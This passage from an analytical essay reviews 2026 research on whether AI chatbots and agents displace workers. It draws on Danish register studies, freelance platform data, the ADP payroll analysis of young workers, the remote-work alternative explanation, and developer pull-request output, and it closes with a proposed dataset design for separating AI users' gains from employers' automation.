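In *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, Humlum and Vestergaard (2026) compared chatbot users with non-users in the same occupation. In late 2024 they surveyed 25,000 Danish workers at 7,000 workplaces, in 11 exposed occupations that included accountants, journalists, software developers and teachers. They linked the answers to official monthly records of pay, hours and occupation up to December 2024, two years after ChatGPT launched.

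Chatbot users earned about 9% more than non-users if their employer encouraged chatbots, and about 4% more if it did not, but they had already earned more before ChatGPT existed. To remove this existing gap, Humlum and Vestergaard used difference-in-differences, which subtracts the change in non-users' pay from the change in users' pay. If both groups' pay rose by 2,000 kroner a month, for example, the estimate would be zero, even if users earned more throughout. The study's estimates for pay and hours were close to zero, and precise enough to rule out average effects larger than 2%. Even people who used chatbots every day, or reported saving more than an hour a day, had no measurable gains.

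Users did change occupations more often. By December 2024, their hours in their latest occupation had increased by about 4% of a full-time job relative to non-users. The earnings of users who switched grew 12 percentage points faster than those of other employed Danes. This is the study's best evidence for the tool-user claim, but it is weak because the earnings comparison is not with non-users who also switched, and there is no evidence that the switchers took anyone's job.

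The survey could also have missed the people the slogan warns about. It went only to people working in one of the 11 occupations in June 2024, so it left out any non-user who had lost her job the year before and moved to another profession. Humlum and Vestergaard partly solve this by comparing workplaces. People who had worked before ChatGPT at workplaces that later encouraged chatbots did not lose hours relative to people elsewhere, whether or not they had since left. Total hours at these workplaces also changed no differently from total hours at other workplaces. Young workers' share of employment had fallen in several of the occupations, but no faster where employers encouraged chatbots. Encouragement could explain at most 0.14 points of a fall of about 0.6 percentage points.

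Difference-in-differences cannot detect a loss that users and non-users share, which is the kind of loss we would expect if the agency reply is right. Humlum and Vestergaard call this the "missing intercept" and looked for a shared loss in other ways. The 11 occupations' share of hours and earnings in the Danish economy stayed at 20%, and 99.5% of non-users said that chatbots had not affected their pay. Denmark in 2024 therefore looked most like the bottom row of the table. The study is much weaker evidence about language-model agents, since it covered chatbots and ended before companies used agents widely.

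A newer Danish study, *AI Adoption and Firm Size* (Bonin, Darougheh and Kuchler, 2026), does find an effect. The researchers tracked monthly employment at firms that first used AI in 2023. Because adopters tend to be larger than other firms, they compared each firm with its own earlier employment trend, then checked whether adopters fell further below trend than non-adopters did. The gap was 6% after two years and 11% by late 2025. It came entirely from adopters with fewer than 100 full-time staff, which hired fewer people but did not lay off more. Employment fell 25% below trend in AI-exposed occupations and 7% below trend in other occupations. The study found no effect on wages.

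The two studies' results may differ mainly because Bonin and colleagues have almost another year of data, and the gap they found was still growing. They also relied on firms' reports of using AI, while Humlum and Vestergaard asked workers whether their employer encouraged chatbots. The main weakness of the newer result is that firms chose when to adopt AI. A small firm that had been growing unusually fast before 2023 would probably have fallen below its earlier trend even without AI.

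If the result is right, it counts against extending the slogan from workers to firms, because the small firms with AI shrank relative to their rivals. It doesn't settle the question for workers, because the remaining staff may have used AI to do the work of the people these firms didn't hire, or the software may have done that work by itself.

### Freelance work and reported dismissals

Freelance markets react faster than payrolls because clients can stop posting jobs. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites a study of one platform where, four months after ChatGPT's release, writing jobs had fallen by 2% and writers' monthly earnings by 5.2%. In another study it cites, demand for freelance writing and translation fell sharply, while demand for machine-learning programming rose by 24%.

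These figures compare kinds of work, not freelancers who use AI with those who don't. But if translators with AI were only taking jobs from translators without it, clients would have no obvious reason to post fewer jobs. The fall in posts suggests that some clients began to produce their own translations with ChatGPT, in which case freelancers would not have kept those jobs by being skilled with AI. However, some clients may have cut their budgets for unrelated reasons, and the early effect on writing jobs was small.

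Employers' accounts come closer to showing who replaced whom. Anthropic's economists interviewed people at 58 of the company's US business customers, according to Under30CEO's *AI Adoption Is Driving Output, Not Layoffs, Anthropic Study Finds*. Five companies had pushed out staff who refused to use AI, which fits the slogan. Only two said AI had fully eliminated a role and caused someone to lose a job. About two thirds had hired fewer people than they otherwise would have, and nine had cut contracted work. Ten had hired more people because of AI, mostly for implementation and IT support.

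The economists chose these companies for variety, so the counts don't show how common each outcome is, and Anthropic customers may be unusually keen on AI. The five cases are also ambiguous, because a company that dismisses people for refusing AI is enforcing a policy, and the colleagues who accepted AI may not have been doing better work. The slower hiring is harder to interpret because no identifiable person lost a job to anyone.

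### The dispute over young workers

The best-known evidence of slower hiring comes from *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026). It uses records from the payroll company ADP, covering between 3.5 and 5 million workers at American employers each month, and divides occupations into five groups by exposure to AI. Between November 2022 and June 2026, employment of workers aged 22 to 25 fell by about 11% in the two most exposed groups and grew by about 10% in the other three. Employment of these workers in the exposed groups was therefore about 19% lower than if it had kept pace with the other groups (89 instead of 110, from a starting level of 100).

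Experienced workers had no comparable gap, and total employment in the most exposed group still grew by about 4%. The gap among young workers came from reduced hiring. Their rate of leaving or losing jobs fell at least as much in the most exposed occupations as in the least exposed. This differs from the usual picture of the tool-user claim, in which someone loses a job to a colleague with better tools. If young people are at least as willing to use AI as their older colleagues, this has not protected them. A defender of the claim could reply that the experienced workers are the ones using AI and no longer need juniors.

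Brynjolfsson and colleagues also used Anthropic's records of how people use Claude to distinguish uses that automate work from uses that complement a worker. Employment among workers aged 22 to 25 was about 10% lower where an occupation's automation score was one standard deviation higher. Complementary use had no clear relationship with employment at that age, but was associated with about 2% higher employment among workers aged 41 to 49. This is their best evidence that AI is involved, because a general slump in office work would not obviously produce the pattern. But the evidence only describes occupations, because ADP removes firms' names from the data, so the researchers can't match it with records of which firms adopted AI.

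They are candid about the threats to a causal reading:

- **Education.** Exposed occupations employ more graduates. When the researchers allow for this, the gap between the most and least exposed groups falls from about 18 percentage points to 9, and the evidence for it becomes much weaker. However, AI may affect graduates precisely because it is good at the kind of knowledge that degrees teach.
- **Earlier trends.** Young people's employment in exposed occupations boomed during the pandemic. Relative to the least exposed group, it rose about 13 points by mid-2020 and has since fallen about 30. The first 13 points of that fall only undid the boom, and the other 17 took it below its level before the pandemic.
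- **The sample.** From 2022 to 2024, the gap was about 13 points in the ADP data but only 2 in a national survey, too small to distinguish from zero. The two sources agree closely on professional, information and financial services.

Lambert and Schindler (2026), in *The Broken Ladder*, think that remote work is a better explanation than AI. It spread after the pandemic in many occupations that are also exposed to AI. Junior staff need more supervision and learn by watching their colleagues (The Irish Times, *What if remote working, not AI, is to blame*, 2026), so employers may prefer experienced people for work done from home.

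Lambert and Schindler compared AI and remote work as explanations for the fall in junior hiring, using data on 243 million new hires and 407 million job advertisements in the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada and Australia. When they considered each explanation separately, a two-standard-deviation increase in exposure to either one predicted a fall of around five percentage points in the junior share of new hires by 2025. When they considered both together, the effect of remote work remained, while the effect of AI shrank sharply and was often indistinguishable from zero. In *Remote work containerized the office, paving the way for AI*, published in his newsletter Forked Lightning, the Harvard economist David Deming notes that the junior share began to fall in early 2022, several months before ChatGPT came out.

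The main weakness of the joint test is that the two kinds of exposure overlap. When causes overlap, a statistical model tends to attribute more of the effect to the one measured more accurately, and an AI exposure score is only an estimate of what AI could do. Brynjolfsson and colleagues repeated the analysis as closely as they could with payroll data, and AI exposure still predicted a fall in junior hiring. They also found slower growth in exposed jobs that people can't do from home, such as bank teller and receptionist. But they defined "junior" by age, while Lambert and Schindler used the seniority of the role, so the two analyses don't match exactly.

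Remote work and AI may also have acted together. Deming suggests that remote work broke junior jobs into routine, machine-processable tasks, making it easier for AI to take them over. If so, neither remote work nor AI alone explains the decline.

The evidence mostly suggests that AI is not the main cause of recent graduates' trouble finding work. OPB's *Many recent grads say AI is making it harder to get a job* (2026) cites a New York Fed analysis, which found that companies are less likely to hire recent graduates for jobs that can be done remotely and that AI did not explain the rise in young people's unemployment. The Economic Policy Institute's *Class of 2026* notes that unemployment also rose among young people without degrees, who are much less likely to work in occupations exposed to AI. Employ America's *Don't blame AI for the rise in recent graduate unemployment* dates the widening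 gap between graduates and other workers to early 2021. More than two years later, in September 2023, only 3.7% of American firms reported using AI.

However, an unemployment rate covers every occupation, so it can hide job losses in some of them. A graduate who wanted to be a programmer but became a shop manager, for example, counts as employed. In the ADP data, growth in less exposed jobs offset most of the young workers' losses in exposed ones.

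Even if AI caused the whole 19% gap, the gap would not show who displaced the missing juniors. Their work could be done by an experienced worker with a chatbot or by the employer's own system. The RAND dissertation describes how juniors can be displaced in hospitals, where AI now does the simpler tasks that new medical coders used to learn on. The experienced coders remain, and demand for their expertise may even rise, but the hospital has fewer ways to train their successors.

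### What developers with AI produce

If workers with AI outcompete others, this should show in what they produce. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (2026) studies a company that told its developers to double their output with AI. It measures output in pull requests, which are proposed changes to a program's code. Pull requests per developer took ten months to nearly double after the announcement, which itself had little effect. Developers' output rose by about 12% when they started using AI and kept growing with use, doubling after roughly nine months. With stricter controls for the calendar month, the estimate at nine months was 1.5 times the original level.

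Comparing developers with their own earlier records controls for lasting differences in skill. But the developers chose when to start using AI and how much to use it, and some may have used it most when their work needed many small changes. Still, the result suggests that experience with AI gives a developer an advantage, at least for a while, over a colleague who is just starting to use it.

Someone also had to review the extra code. Each reviewer handled about twice as many pull requests as before, and automated review soon covered more of them than people did. More and more of the remaining human reviews were approvals without comment. A reviewer who approves everything does not change the accuracy. Some of these reviewers may have read the code carefully and found nothing wrong, but it is impossible to tell from the approvals alone.

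MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity* (September 2026) reports that Demirer, Musolff and Yang found AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, without a corresponding rise in downloads. An employer who relied on the 180% figure might cut ten developers to about four (10/2.8 ≈ 3.6), when maintaining the same rate of releases might still take about eight (10/1.3 ≈ 7.7).

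The lack of growth in downloads also bears on the tool-user claim, because developers compete for users. If they all release more software but the public downloads no more of it, their gains partly cancel out. This fits Dalvi's argument that skill with AI gives no lasting protection. However, downloads may take longer to rise than releases.

### A dataset that could separate the predictions

Brynjolfsson and colleagues say that the ideal data for checking whether their results generalise would cover every job in the economy, with frequent updates and each worker's age and occupation. That would give a much better estimate of the total in the table at the start of this section, but still not the difference between users and non-users. To separate the two predictions, researchers would need to link three kinds of record:

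- **Each worker's use of AI.** Software logs could show when a worker started, how often they use it, and which tasks they hand over completely.
- **The employer's autonomous use.** For each workplace, the records would show which tasks agents complete with no employee involved, and when this began.
- **Later hiring, pay and dismissals.** The records would have to follow people after they leave, and include applicants whom the employer turned down. Otherwise they would miss the young people who never got a first job.

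The tool-user claim predicts that users do better than non-users in the same job, whether or not their employer has agents. The agency reply predicts that both groups do worse once the employer introduces agents. Suppose a large company followed its accountants for two years, with these results:

| | Users still employed, per 100 | Non-users still employed, per 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Offices without agents | 92 | 88 |
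| Offices with agents | 74 | 70 |

In this example, using AI improves an accountant's chances by 4 in 100, while the employer's agents reduce them by 18 in 100. The slogan would be true in that users do better than non-users, but it would mislead accountants about the main danger, which is the employer's agents.

Even these records would not be enough if ambitious workers adopted AI first, or if struggling offices introduced agents to save money. The company could avoid both problems by randomly choosing which workers to offer AI training and which offices get agents first. Researchers would also have to follow the company's competitors, because an office with agents might keep all its staff by winning customers from another firm, whose accountants would then lose their jobs.

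Denmark already has much of this data. Its registers record pay, hours and jobs every month, and researchers have linked them to surveys of workers and firms. The biggest gap is in records of which tasks AI systems complete without an employee, because asking firms whether they use AI does not reveal this.
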